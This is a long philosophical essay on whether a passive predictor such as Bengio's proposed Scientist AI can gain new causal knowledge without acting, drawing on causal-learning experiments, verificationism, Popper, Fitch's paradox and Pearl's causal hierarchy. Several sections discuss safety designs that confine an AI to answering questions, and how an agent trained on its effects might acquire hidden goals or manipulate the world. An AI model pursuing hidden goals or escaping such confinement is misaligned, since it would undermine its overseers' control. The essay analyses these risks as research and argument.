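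They argue that a Predictor trained this way is unlikely to be dangerous by accident. To carry out a difficult harmful plan, it would have to underestimate the danger in many answers that fit together. In his talk, Bengio compared this to winning at Go by choosing moves at random. If one move in a hundred is good and the game takes a hundred good moves, the chance of winning is 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰.

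According to the paper's main theorem, the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group with similar training scores, before training has favoured some over others. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. But nobody has measured either number for a real system. The claim that *C* is small depends on the ban on rewarding a Predictor for its effects, so the argument would not cover a Predictor that learned by trial and error in the world.

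Sutton, by contrast, thinks an agent has to correct its beliefs by seeing what follows from its own actions. Bengio and his co-authors see that feedback as a likely source of hidden goals. Both could be right, since a system that learns about the world from this feedback might also learn to manipulate the world.

Separate code, called the Scaffold, carries out any actions, and people can read and check this code. It can search the web, query a database or run a program for the Predictor. Documents it finds go through the same rewriting as the original data before the Predictor uses them. The Scaffold can also withhold an answer if the Predictor estimates that the answer is too likely to cause harm.

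### The reply to the demand for experiments

In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues consider the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments, ask targeted questions and adapt as it goes. They answer that who acts is a separate question from which component has to stay honest. The Scaffold or human researchers can run the experiments, and the Predictor can use the results as background for its next answer. It doesn't need retraining each time, because the results can go into *x* in the formula.

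They allow the Predictor to use a tool only to get closer to the right probability for the current question, and using it must not train the Predictor to steer events. If a program learns which tools to use, its measure of success should be better predictions, not some result in the world. They leave the design of a full agent of this kind for later work.

The reply refutes the claim that the *Predictor* must experiment, but it still requires that something does. The accuracy argument in the main text also depends on this, because it assumes that the data become more and more informative about the true causal model, until they reveal everything about it that observable facts can. More computing power brings the Predictor's answers closer to the posterior, but the posterior itself may be far from the truth if the records are misleading or incomplete. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that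 their theorems don't settle whether a real dataset would contain enough information about the hazards that matter. So the design relies on somebody having done the right experiments, and can itself only recommend them.

### Learning to experiment from recordings

A passive learner might be able to learn both what other people's experiments found and how to run new ones. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) published an early test of this idea in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They compared it to asking whether someone could become a scientist by reading a textbook about earlier experiments, and then run successful new ones.

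One experiment used artificial systems of five variables, A to E, some of which affected others. Every episode used a new system. For the first five steps, an agent could set one variable at a time to 4 or −4 and see how the others responded. It then had to make a particular variable as large as possible. An expert program did this by setting each variable once, working out the connections and choosing the best action. The learning agent trained only on recordings of the expert, by predicting its next action.

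D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 arrangements of the training systems. The two could still rise and fall together if another variable affected both. In the test systems, D was the strongest influence on E or on the path from the strongest influence. An agent that had only memorised which variables usually affect E would have ignored D.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the best action more often than several simpler rules did, such as repeating whatever had produced the highest value or picking the variable most correlated with the target. In a harder version with ten variables, a cue showed which five were relevant. The agent learned to experiment on only those five, even when that combination was new to it.

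The agent coped less well with new systems when the training arrangements were cut to 428, and it did poorly with 195. It also did much worse if it skipped the experiments during the test, and watching the new system run undisturbed helped only a little.

That last result shows that someone had to intervene, which supports step 3 for claims about causes. It doesn't support step 4, because it leaves open whether the learner had to be the one intervening. The agent couldn't watch *somebody else* experiment on the new system in either comparison. The expert set every variable once, so a recording of another agent doing this would have contained much the same information.

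Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a language model that had only learned to predict text. In their game, one hidden property (colour, shape or texture) determined which object would earn a reward, and the model could change objects to find out which. It first saw four worked examples in which the answer was always one of the same two properties. It could then identify the third, but only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. It had some help, because it chose its actions from a short list and the researchers had selected the best of ten sets of examples.

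A learner can passively receive data that is interventional rather than observational. If a scientist sets a variable and writes down what happened, the report still describes an intervention when somebody else reads it. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) makes a related point about scientific writing, which is full of claims about what happens when someone holds a variable fixed or changes it. A language model picks up patterns in these claims, and the patterns reflect real causes because the writers understood them. The model could hardly learn such patterns for a system that nobody has experimented on or understood.

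### What a watcher misses

A watcher and an experimenter who see the same results have, in principle, the same evidence, but people often learn less by watching. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) asked 306 adults to work out how a machine worked. Some of the four objects they were given were "nexioms", which could turn the machine on. Under one rule any single nexiom was enough, and under the other all of them had to be on the machine together.

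A third of the participants chose their own tests. Each of the others was paired with one of these explorers. Half of them watched their partner's tests and results. The rest proposed tests of their own but received the results of their partner's. The differences were largest under the rule that needed all the nexioms:

| Role | Identified exactly the right objects | Identified the rule |
|---|---|---|
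| Chose tests and saw their results | 69% | 82% |
| Watched someone else's tests and results | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests but received someone else's results | 12% | 57% |

The watchers had all the information the explorers had, so a perfect reasoner would have done equally well in either role. The explorers may have done better because each test addressed a possibility they were already considering. The proposers saw results that didn't address their questions, which seems to have been worse than asking no questions at all. If one party acts while another learns, it is therefore important that the results address the learner's questions.

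This may be a fact about human attention more than about knowledge. Samiei and colleagues also tested six language models from 2025 and found that they did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests. Under the harder rule, the best model, GPT-5, identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 attempts, while 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests did so.

Recordings of experts rarely show what happens after a beginner's mistake, but a model that can try things will soon learn this. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) compared language models that only imitated experts with models that also learned, without rewards, from the results of their own actions. The second group did better in all eight environments, which included web navigation and tool use.

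*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) traces the weakness of passive agents to the same kind of gap. An agent trained on another agent's data saw too few situations, so its predictions about the rest were poor. It then chose actions that looked good only because those predictions were wrong. Giving it the other agent's starting settings did not help. The paper proposes either letting the agent add some data of its own or training it on data that someone gathered by exploring widely. The second remedy matters for step 4 because it leaves the learner passive. The learner lacked data from enough situations, and another party can supply that data if it knows what is missing.

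### Branwen and the value of choosing

The writer Gwern Branwen thinks a passive system will fall behind here. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Branwen argues, partly on economic grounds, against confining AI to answering questions while people act. If a person's approval takes up half the time of a process, speeding up everything else can at most double its speed, so companies will be tempted to remove the person. Users also generally want a result rather than advice on how to get it.

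The other part is about intelligence. Some data are much more informative than others, and an agent can look for the data it needs. Suppose we want to find a new material's melting point to within one degree, and it could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000 degrees. Someone who can choose the temperatures will test 500 first, then 250 or 750, and so on. Each test halves the range, so ten are enough. If the temperatures come at random, getting equally close will take about a thousand tests. For a maximum error of ε, as a fraction of the range, the number of tests grows roughly as log(1/ε) with chosen temperatures and 1/ε with random ones.

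The difference can be even larger when success is rare. A robot arm moving at random will probably never grip anything, so a recording of its movements would teach a learner almost nothing about gripping. An agent can try its best guess, improve it and try again. Branwen also gives the example of AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. It first learned to predict human moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that were not in the human games.

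Branwen adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a passive system, because it can choose to only answer questions. This is true of the best possible agent, if it has enough data to learn when acting is pointless. But it doesn't follow that an agent trained in practice will honestly report what it finds, which is the main thing Bengio wants.

The person or program that chooses the data doesn't have to be the one that learns from them. In the melting example, a Predictor could give probabilities for every temperature, the Scaffold could pick the temperature that would halve the range, and a technician could heat the sample. They would still need only ten tests. Most of the benefit comes from using what is already known to choose the next test, and a question-answering system can help with that.

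Splitting acting from learning does take more time. Sending ten messages to a technician is easy, but AlphaGo needed an enormous number of games, and no person could have approved each move. A program could approve the moves instead, and it might be safe to let a program play Go without approval. Branwen's economic argument may be harder to answer. Even if a divided system can discover everything that an agent can, people may not be willing to wait for it. But this is a prediction about what people will build, whereas step 4 is about what a passive learner could know.

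Sutton's complaint that hand-maintained systems can't outgrow the people who maintain them applies only partly to the Predictor. People would have to specify which records count as plain facts, and they would probably run many of the experiments. But they would not have to correct the Predictor's beliefs one by one, as the builders of CYC had to, because new records would change many of its probabilities at once. The main limit would be producing good data rather than checking beliefs, and an agent that has to wait for a cell culture to grow faces that limit too.

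### Whether the two parts make an agent

Another objection is that the actor and the learner are not really separate. In a forum discussion of the 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, one commenter wrote that if people plan to do the experiments an AI system suggests, or act on its advice in any way, "then it's an agent". Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on how people train it, not on how they use it. A third wondered whether "the model + the way it is used" might be an agent even if the model alone was not.

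The most helpful reply in the discussion distinguished agents from question-answering systems by what determines their answers. An agent chooses its outputs to bring about a result, so what it says depends on how it expects people to respond. A question-answering system that works as intended gives the answer it considers true, whatever people will do with it. Suppose the Predictor considers fungicide the more informative test, and the gardener usually does the opposite of what it recommends. An agent that wanted the fungicide used would recommend fresh soil, but the Predictor would still recommend the fungicide.

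This shows that acting on a system's answers does not turn the system into an agent. Bengio and his co-authors accept, though, that the system and whoever acts on its answers can together form one. Their 2025 proposal describes building such an agent by repeatedly asking Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, doing it, and feeding back what happened. A commenter gave the simpler example of asking for a robot's code and installing whatever comes back. A careless user could therefore create an agent by accident.

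This is a serious concern for safety, but on the question about knowledge the objection helps a defender of step 4 less than it might seem to. If the Predictor, the Scaffold and the laboratory together make up one agent, then that agent has acted and verified its own predictions, as step 4 requires. But the part that formed the theory has only learned from records and calculated. The defender can keep step 4 only by giving up the conclusion people usually draw from it, that a passive system has nothing to contribute to new knowledge.

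### Who the knower is

This problem arose in human science long before it arose in AI. In 1985 the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done the work alone. He thought we must say either that a person can know something based on evidence that only other people have, or that the group knows it. The first option rejects step 4 for individuals, while the second keeps step 4 but allows the knower to be a whole laboratory or research community.

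We can say that Galle was the first to know Neptune was there and Le Verrier learned this when Galle's letter arrived, or that the two of them discovered the planet together. Both descriptions fit the same facts, and I doubt that any experiment could show which is right.

However, a group doesn't know something merely because its members have taken the necessary actions. The Cambridge Observatory had recorded Neptune weeks before Galle found it, but that evidence had not changed anyone's beliefs. Sutton's robot with the false doorway has the same problem, though it is a single machine.

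A reasonable condition, then, is that a failed test can change the belief it tested. A laboratory can meet this condition by reporting its failures to the theorist, and a Predictor can meet it if the Scaffold supplies the results or someone includes them in the next round of training. A Predictor that never receives another record can't meet it for anything that only a new experiment would reveal. It might still hold many true beliefs, but someone else would have to find its errors.

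The condition also applies when every part is a program. One program might propose experiments, while another controls the equipment, a third records the results and a fourth updates the theory. If the third drops every run in which nothing happened, the fourth will assign high confidence to effects that don't exist. Even after acting and checking its predictions thousands of times, the system as a whole won't have established whether they are true.

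## Whether an untestable prediction can be knowledge

Step 1 of the argument is that a claim counts as knowledge only if someone can verify it. A mathematician can do this by checking a proof, an astronomer by observing the sky, and a theorist by relying on someone else's observations. If Step 1 is right, an untestable prediction is never knowledge. Most people would probably agree, but "untestable" has at least three meanings, and Step 1 is much more plausible under some of them than others.

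### Three meanings of "untestable"

A prediction is untestable in principle if no one can describe an observation that would count for or against it. The English philosopher A. J. Ayer gave the example of the metaphysician F. H. Bradley's remark that "the Absolute enters into, but is itself incapable of, evolution and progress".

Other predictions are untestable only because we currently lack the means to test them. When Ayer published *Language, Truth and Logic* in 1936, no rocket could reach the Moon, so nobody could find out whether there were mountains on its far side. Ayer still considered the claim verifiable in principle, because he knew what he would look for if he got there. A Soviet spacecraft photographed the far side in 1959.

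Finally, one learner may be unable to test a prediction that other people can test. A man who can't tell red from green may be unable to see whether a tomato is ripe, but his daughter can.

In *Beyond Falsifiability* (2018), the physicist Sean Carroll sorts theories into five levels of testability. At the first level, no conceivable result would conflict with the theory. At the second, we can imagine a test but could never do it, such as looking at a part of the universe whose light can't reach us. At the third, the laws of physics allow a test but nobody will ever manage it, such as one that needs a particle accelerator the size of the galaxy. At the fourth, people can test the theory only in part, and at the fifth, someone can carry out a decisive test. Carroll thinks the important line is between the first level and the second, because a theory at any of the higher levels might be true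 even if we never find out. His levels are about what people in general can do, so none of them covers a test that one learner can perform and another can't.

The four-step argument needs the third meaning, because its conclusion is about a passive learner. The predictions in dispute, such as whether a new drug works, are testable in principle, and usually today by anyone with a laboratory and some patients, but not by the passive learner. Step 1, however, gets its plausibility from the first meaning. If nothing could ever count against a claim, it is hard to see how anyone could have found out that it was true. That reasoning doesn't apply when one person is unable to check a claim. The colour-blind man, for example, knows that the tomato is ripe once his daughter has told him.

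Sutton explicitly adopts the third meaning, since his principle requires an AI to "verify that knowledge itself". His reason, however, concerned maintaining large systems, not single claims.

Nobody has checked a new claim yet, and a defender might argue that this makes new claims different. But then the problem is that the claim is untested, not that this learner can't test it. Until somebody tests a drug in a trial, a person with a laboratory doesn't know whether it works any more than a person without one does.

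### Ayer's two kinds of verification

Ayer was a logical positivist, one of a group of philosophers in the 1920s and 1930s who held that metaphysical claims are meaningless rather than true or false. He proposed a criterion for meaning, not for knowledge. In the passage reprinted as *Ayer's Verificationism*, he says that a sentence is factually significant to a person only if that person knows which observations would lead them to accept or reject it. They don't have to be able to make those observations, so someone who could describe the right drug trial but could never run it would meet this criterion.

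Ayer distinguished two senses of "verifiable". A claim is verifiable in the strong sense if experience could establish it conclusively, and in the weak sense if experience could make it probable. The strong sense excludes too much. It rules out "Arsenic is poisonous", which covers an unlimited number of cases, so no finite number of poisonings can establish it with certainty. It also rules out claims about the remote past, which can never be more than highly probable. Some positivists accepted that laws of nature were nonsense, but called them an important kind of nonsense. Ayer thought this was just hedging.

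If a claim qualified whenever observations could conclusively prove *or* disprove it, the law about arsenic would qualify, because a single healthy arsenic-eater would refute it. But *Verificationism* (2011), a set of University of Notre Dame lecture notes, points out that claims combining "every" and "some" would still fail. For example, no finite list of cures can prove that every disease has a cure, because there could always be another disease. Nor can any series of failures disprove it, because there could always be another treatment to try.

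So Ayer had to define the weak sense he relied on. In 1936 he proposed that a claim is verifiable if, together with other premises, it implies an observation that those premises alone don't. This is roughly how people test claims about things they can't see. "This liquid consists of H₂O molecules" implies no observation on its own. If we add that such liquids boil at 100°C at sea level, it implies that this one will.

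Isaiah Berlin noticed that Ayer had put no limits on the other premises. "The Absolute is lazy" counts as verifiable if we add the premise "if the Absolute is lazy, then this is red", because the two together imply that this is red and the added premise alone doesn't. Every sentence meets Ayer's definition in the same way, so the definition excludes nothing.

Ayer tried again in 1946. This time the other premises had to be observations, truths of logic or definition, or claims that had already passed. The logician Alonzo Church replied with an argument that needs only three unrelated observations, for example that it is raining, that the cat is asleep and that the kettle is hot. Church's method combines them with the sentence about the Absolute:

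Either it is not raining and the cat is asleep, or the kettle is hot and the Absolute is not lazy.

1. Add the premise that it is raining. This rules out the first half, so the kettle must be hot. Rain alone doesn't imply a hot kettle, so the combined statement passes Ayer's test.
2. Now that it has passed, we may use the combined statement as a premise. Add "the Absolute is lazy". This rules out the second half, so the cat must be asleep. The combined statement doesn't imply that by itself, so "the Absolute is lazy" passes too.

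The combined statement could imply a sleeping cat by itself, if its second half did. In that case, "the Absolute is not lazy" would pass Ayer's test instead, because it would imply a sleeping cat when combined with the statement that the kettle is hot. This would be no better for Ayer.

The problem in Berlin's example is fairly clearly that nobody has any reason to believe that if the Absolute is lazy then this is red, so seeing something red is no evidence about the Absolute. We could instead treat the observation like the reports of Vulcan, and ask how much more likely it is if the claim is true, given what we already have good reason to believe. But likelihood comes in degrees and depends on what else the learner knows, so this repair does not give step 1 the sharp line it needs between what can and can't be knowledge.

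### What Popper and Deutsch thought tests were for

Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that some possible observation could conflict with it. People often cite him to argue that untestable claims aren't knowledge, but he was asking what makes a theory scientific. In *Science*, a published lecture, Popper (1957) recalled wondering in 1919 why the theories of Freud and Alfred Adler seemed so unlike Einstein's. He once told Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler, who hadn't seen the child, explained the case easily and said he was sure because of his "thousandfold experience". Popper replied that Adler would presumably now count this case as further experience.

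Popper concluded that Adler's theory could explain anything a person might do, so its successes were very weak evidence for it. According to the theory, a man who pushes a child into the water feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to commit a crime, while a man who jumps in to save the child feels inferior and needs to prove that he dares to attempt the rescue. Einstein's theory implied that the Sun's gravity would shift the apparent positions of nearby stars by a definite amount, so photographs of the 1919 eclipse could have counted against it by showing no such shift.

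Popper proposed falsifiability as a way to separate science from everything else. He said it was not a test of whether a theory is meaningful, true or acceptable. He thought that much of what Freud and Adler said was important, and that nearly all scientific theories began as myths. He believed, for example, that Empedocles' ancient story of evolution by trial and error anticipated a later scientific theory. The positivists in Vienna took falsifiability to be a new criterion of meaning, despite his protests.

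Falsifiability would also be a poor criterion of knowledge. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because one black swan would refute it. "There is a black swan somewhere" is not, because however many white swans we find, a black one might be in the next lake. Yet we know that there are black swans, because people have seen them in Australia. A defender of step 1 can answer that somebody checked "this swan is black", which could have turned out false, and that the general claim follows logically. That is a good answer, but it allows us to know a claim by testing a different one.

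Some philosophers doubt that falsifiability separates science from non-science, as Norton does in *Why Falsifiability does not Demarcate Science from Pseudoscience* (2025). Carroll points out that astronomers didn't declare Newton's theory false when Uranus strayed from its predicted path.

The physicist David Deutsch agrees with much of Popper but thinks testing plays a smaller part in science than people suppose. In *The Fabric of Reality*, he considers the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. It is easy to test, but nobody has tested it, and we rightly presume it is false because it doesn't explain how the cure would work. Nobody could test all the endless theories like this. Deutsch argues that people reject the overwhelming majority of theories for being bad explanations, without testing them.

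In *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, Deutsch (2015) calls an explanation bad if it fails to account for what it is supposed to explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. A test is an experiment whose result could create a problem for a theory. But a failed prediction doesn't refute the theory unless there is a good rival explanation. In 2011, for instance, physicists measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Nobody came up with a good explanation involving new physics, and the cause turned out to be a badly attached optical cable.

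If Deutsch is right, a passive learner can do much of the work of science by comparing new ideas with existing explanations and discarding most of the bad ones. But criticism alone can mislead. Doctors knew that aspirin relieved pain for about seventy years before anyone worked out how, and a critic who insisted on a mechanism would have rejected it along with the grass cure for colds. Trying aspirin on people with headaches was a more reliable way to judge it. And although we may know without a test that grass doesn't cure colds, our confidence depends on what others have learned about colds, partly from tests.

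### Tomorrow, distant space and the lost past

On 2 August 2027 the Moon will completely cover the Sun as seen from Luxor in Egypt. Nobody can test this prediction before then, but it would be strange to say that astronomers don't know it.

Astronomers' prediction of an eclipse can count as knowledge before the eclipse happens, because the theory behind it has passed its tests on many earlier eclipses. A strict verificationist could say that astronomers have only a well-founded expectation until the sky goes dark. This view is consistent, but it would also mean that nobody knows whether a dropped cup will fall.

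Carroll's example of two theories of gravity is a problem for this reply. One theory is Einstein's, and the other is identical except that gravity becomes repulsive in the year 2100. The two have passed all the same tests and are equally falsifiable, but no sensible physicist would consider them equally likely. If we change the date to 1 August 2027, the second theory implies that nobody will be standing in Luxor to watch the eclipse. No test so far has counted against this theory, but we reject it because it adds a complication that explains nothing. So even this ordinary piece of knowledge depends partly on a judgement we can't make by testing.

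Inheriting support from a well-tested theory doesn't guarantee that a prediction is true, either. Le Verrier predicted both Neptune and Vulcan from the same well-tested theory, and Vulcan didn't exist. Both predictions required him to add a guess about unseen matter, whereas the eclipse follows from the motions of bodies that astronomers have tracked for centuries. A prediction seems to inherit less support the more somebody has to add to the theory to derive it.

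We will never be able to test some predictions. The expansion of the universe is accelerating, so a spaceship that travels far enough will pass a point from which no signal can reach us. Yudkowsky says in *The Fabric of Real Things* that the ship's continued existence past that point is true but not testable. He makes a similar argument about a photon in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*. If the photon vanished once we could no longer interact with it, the laws of physics would need an extra clause to say so. Like the clause about the year 2100, it would complicate the theory without explaining anything. Yudkowsky therefore distinguishes between believing in invisible things that our tested laws imply and believing in ones that they don't.

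A reader of that essay replied that arguing about what happens beyond the horizon is pointless, because people who disagree about it expect exactly the same experiences. But the answer matters if Yudkowsky's ship is carrying colonists, because whoever pays for it has to judge whether they will be alive when they arrive. Another reader saw no difference between sending colonists out of reach and sending them on a journey that will end after the sender's death. A better reply for a verificationist is that the colonists can check whether they still exist, so the claim is testable in principle, though not by us. This reply preserves step 1 in its first meaning but gives up the third meaning.

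Our grounds for such beliefs also vary. In *Cosmological Horizons*, Swinburne describes two ways to reason about what lies beyond the limit of observation. We can use physical laws to predict how a galaxy we have observed will develop after we lose sight of it. For regions we have never seen, we have to assume that conditions are broadly the same as here. The second inference is weaker, and Carroll thinks cosmologists should take seriously the possibility that very distant regions are quite different.

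Claims about the past raise the same issue. When Galle found Neptune, the number of leaves on the nearest tree was either odd or even. One answer is true, but presumably nobody counted, and the leaves have left no trace. This is a problem for anyone who thinks untestable claims are meaningless, though Ayer could reply that somebody standing under the tree could have counted them. It is not a problem for step 1, because nobody claims to *know* the answer.

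Yudkowsky gives a different sort of example, the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever find evidence of whether this happened, but we know it didn't, because well-tested physics makes it extremely improbable. The same physics gives us no reason to think that a tree had an odd number of leaves rather than an even number, so we can't know which it was.

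These examples suggest a weaker version of step 1, that a claim about the world can be knowledge if somebody has tested it or if it follows closely enough from tested claims. This version seems right, but it doesn't help the four-step argument, because a passive learner could meet the condition without doing any tests by working out a new consequence of well-tested theories. The learner couldn't meet it for a claim that existing theories leave open, such as whether an unusual new drug works, but neither could anyone else until someone ran a trial.

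### The Church–Fitch result

The uncounted leaves also lead to a famous proof. An anonymous referee sent it to the philosopher Frederic Fitch in 1945, and Fitch published it in 1963. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitch’s Paradox of Knowability* (2002), the referee was Alonzo Church, the logician who had objected to Ayer's definition, but this became known only in 2005.

The proof is about the thesis that every truth is knowable. Let *Kp* mean that somebody knows *p* at some time, and let ◇ mean "it is possible that". The thesis is that if *p* is true, then ◇*Kp*.

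1. Suppose that *p* is a truth that nobody ever knows. Then "*p* and not *Kp*" is true.
2. If every truth is knowable, somebody could know that one as well, so ◇*K*(*p* and not *Kp*).
3. Anyone who knew it would know both halves. They would know *p*, so *Kp* would be true.
4. They would also know that nobody ever knows *p*. People can only know what is true, so *Kp* would be false.
5. *Kp* can't be both true and false, so nobody could know "*p* and not *Kp*". This contradicts line 2.

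Suppose the number of leaves was even and nobody ever knows this. Somebody could have found out that the number was even by counting, but then it would have been false that nobody ever knows it. So nobody could have known both facts together. If there are any truths that nobody ever knows, there are therefore also truths that nobody can know. Anyone who says every truth is knowable has to accept that every truth is known by somebody at some time.

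Philosophers have suggested several ways to avoid this conclusion. Dorothy Edgington points out that people in one possible situation might know something about another. If somebody had counted the leaves, they might have known that in *our* situation the number was even and nobody ever knew. Critics doubt that people in a merely possible situation could pick out ours to think about. Neil Tennant restricts the thesis to truths that someone could know without contradiction. This blocks the proof, but some philosophers object that he has no other good reason for the restriction. Others change the rules of logic so that "there are no unknown truths" doesn't imply "every truth is known". But they must still accept that if nobody ever knows *p*, then *p* is not the case, which is hard to believe when *p* is about the number of leaves.

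The result concerns whether all truths can be known. None of its premises are about testing, observation or action, so it has no bearing on whether knowledge requires tests. It is a serious problem for philosophers who define truth as what people could verify, but someone who accepts step 1 can agree that many truths are unknowable.

### Whether passing tests is enough

Even if knowledge always required tests, passing them might not be enough. Carroll's two theories of gravity have passed the same tests, and they can't both be true.

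Suppose a harbour has five storms a year, each lasting three days. One forecaster always says that tomorrow will be like today. She is wrong ten times a year, on the first day of each storm and the first day after it, so she is right 97% of the time. Another forecaster correctly predicts when every storm will start and end, but also gives twelve false alarms. He makes more mistakes, but a fishing crew should listen to him, because the first forecaster never warns them before a storm starts.

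Kearney and Pilarski's experiment with an elbow motor had a similar result. The learner that only tracked the current angle had a lower error than the one that anticipated changes. But engineers use predictions like these to help control artificial limbs, and a signal that changes at the same time as the elbow angle does not help a controller that has to respond before the elbow moves.

Kearney and Pilarski also argue that accuracy always depends on which situations we count. They start from a well-known case by the philosopher Alvin Goldman. A driver who is generally good at recognising barns sees one and correctly believes that it is a barn. He doesn't know that the area is full of fakes, built as painted fronts, and that he is looking at the only real one. His method is reliable across the country but unreliable on this road, and no fact about the world determines which of these we should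 measure. Comparing the forecasters raises the same problem, because the second does better if we count only the days when the weather changes.

Popper thought that a successful prediction should count in a theory's favor only if it was risky, meaning that without the theory we would have expected something else. Anybody would expect tomorrow's weather to be like today's, so a forecaster who predicts that takes no risk. Popper's criterion helps a little, but someone still has to decide which risks matter, and a low average error doesn't show that they chose well.

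An agent can make this mistake about itself. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, put an agent in a walled pen in the video game *Minecraft* and had two learners predict whether it would touch something if it reached out. One learner used 100 pixels from the agent's view. The other had a single input that never changed, so it could only repeat what the agent had last felt. They then compared the learners on a measure that an agent can calculate for itself, which estimates how far a learner still is from the best it can do with its inputs. The second learner scored better, presumably because so little was possible with one unchanging input.

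The agent also had to use its first predictions to predict whether it would touch something if it turned left or right. The predictions that relied on the second learner were badly wrong, but the agent's own measure barely showed this. This matters for Sutton's principle, since he wants an AI to be able to tell for itself whether it is working. The agent had acted and compared its predictions with what it felt, but it gave the wrong learner the better grade. Kearney and colleagues suggest also checking whether a learner's inputs are relevant to what it is predicting.

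Deutsch imagines an alien machine that correctly predicts the result of any experiment but explains nothing. Given a description of a spaceship, it could predict that the ship would explode on take-off, but not explain why or how to build a better one. Deutsch grants that the machine would in some sense contain the knowledge needed to build a spaceship. He compares it to the physical world, which also provides the result of any experiment we carry out without explaining it. People with the machine could close their laboratories, but they would still have to think of the theories and decide which experiments to ask about.

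## What observation leaves open about cause and effect

Nobody has Deutsch's machine, so anyone who wants to know how an experiment would turn out has to run it, find someone who has run it, or work out the result from other evidence. The easiest evidence to get is usually a record of what happened when nobody interfered. But such a record, however long, can't by itself establish what causes what. Researchers have proved this as a theorem, which is the best formal support for step 3 in its strong sense, where acting means intervening.

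### Two lamps

Suppose a locked panel has two lamps, X and Y. Every minute, each lamp is either on (1) or off (0). Someone watches for a long time and finds that each lamp is on half the time and that both are in the same state 80% of the time. So both lamps are on in 40% of minutes, both off in 40%, only X on in 10%, and only Y on in 10%.

At least three kinds of wiring would produce these figures.

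- **X drives Y.** X follows a coin toss inside the panel. Y copies X 80% of the time and does the opposite the rest of the time.
- **Y drives X.** This is the same arrangement with the lamps swapped.
- **A hidden coin drives both.** Neither lamp affects the other, but each independently matches the coin about 88.7% of the time. They agree when both match it or both fail to, and 0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.8.

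Whichever wiring the panel contains, Y is on in 80% of the minutes when the watcher sees X on. Suppose an electrician disconnects X from whatever controls it and switches X on. If X drives Y, Y still copies X, and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.8. If Y drives X, or the coin drives both, Y is unaffected and the probability is 0.5.

| Wiring | Y is on when we see X on | Y is on when we switch X on | X is on when we switch Y on |
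|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Y drives X | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| A hidden coin drives both | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Switching X on therefore shows whether X drives Y. If X doesn't drive Y, the electrician also has to switch Y on to find out whether Y drives X or a hidden coin drives both. Watching for longer can't replace either experiment, because all three panels would go on producing the same figures. Timing would help a little, because if X always changed just before Y, we could rule out Y driving X. But a hidden coin could still set X first and Y a moment later.

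The watcher can still narrow down the answer. X and Y were both on in 40% of all minutes, and X was on alone in another 10%. Switching X on would have changed nothing in those minutes. In the other half X was off, so the watcher never saw what Y would have done with X on. P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) could therefore be anything from 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the wiring. By the same reasoning, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) could be anything from 0.1 to 0.6. These ranges overlap, so switching X on might make Y *less* likely to be on, although the lamps are usually both on or both off.

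The same thing can happen in medicine. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74% survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But if doctors gave the drug to everyone, only 25% would survive, and if they gave it to nobody, 40% would. A quarter of the patients are naturally resistant to the disease. With the drug, all of these patients survive and everyone else dies. Doctors usually prescribe it for patients with high blood pressure, and in this population only resistant patients have high blood pressure. The drug looks effective because most of the people who take it were likely to survive anyway.

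### The causal hierarchy theorem

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three layers, which correspond roughly to seeing, doing and imagining. If X and Y are parts of the system that can each be on or off, a layer 1 question is how likely Y is to be on when we see X on. A layer 2 question is how likely Y is to be on if we switch X on. A layer 3 question is whether Y would have been on a minute ago if X had been off.

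A complete causal model determines the answers to questions in all three layers. For each variable, it has a function that computes the variable's value from other variables and from background factors outside the model. It also gives the probabilities of those factors. The intervention do(*X* = *x*) replaces the function for *X* with the fixed value *x* and leaves the other functions unchanged.

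A higher layer "collapses" to a lower one for a given model if every model that agrees with it on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1 for the lamps, watching them would be enough to predict every experiment. Bareinboim and colleagues proved that, for any higher and lower layer, the set of models for which the higher collapses to the lower has measure zero. This is the causal hierarchy theorem, and *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives the formal version. The measure is Lebesgue measure, the usual generalisation of length, area and volume, over a suitable encoding of the models in which those that agree on layer 3 count as one. The theorem covers models with finitely many variables, each with finitely many values, and no causal loops, and it allows for hidden common causes.

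Bareinboim and colleagues summarize the theorem by saying that the layers "almost always separate in a measure-theoretic sense". "Almost always" here means that exceptions can exist, but someone who picked a model at random would have zero probability of picking one. In the same way, a dart that lands at a random point on a dartboard has zero probability of hitting a line drawn on it, because the line has no area. Observation can still be informative under the theorem, since layer 2 fails to collapse if observation leaves even one of its answers open. For example, the watcher knew that P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) wasn't 0.2.

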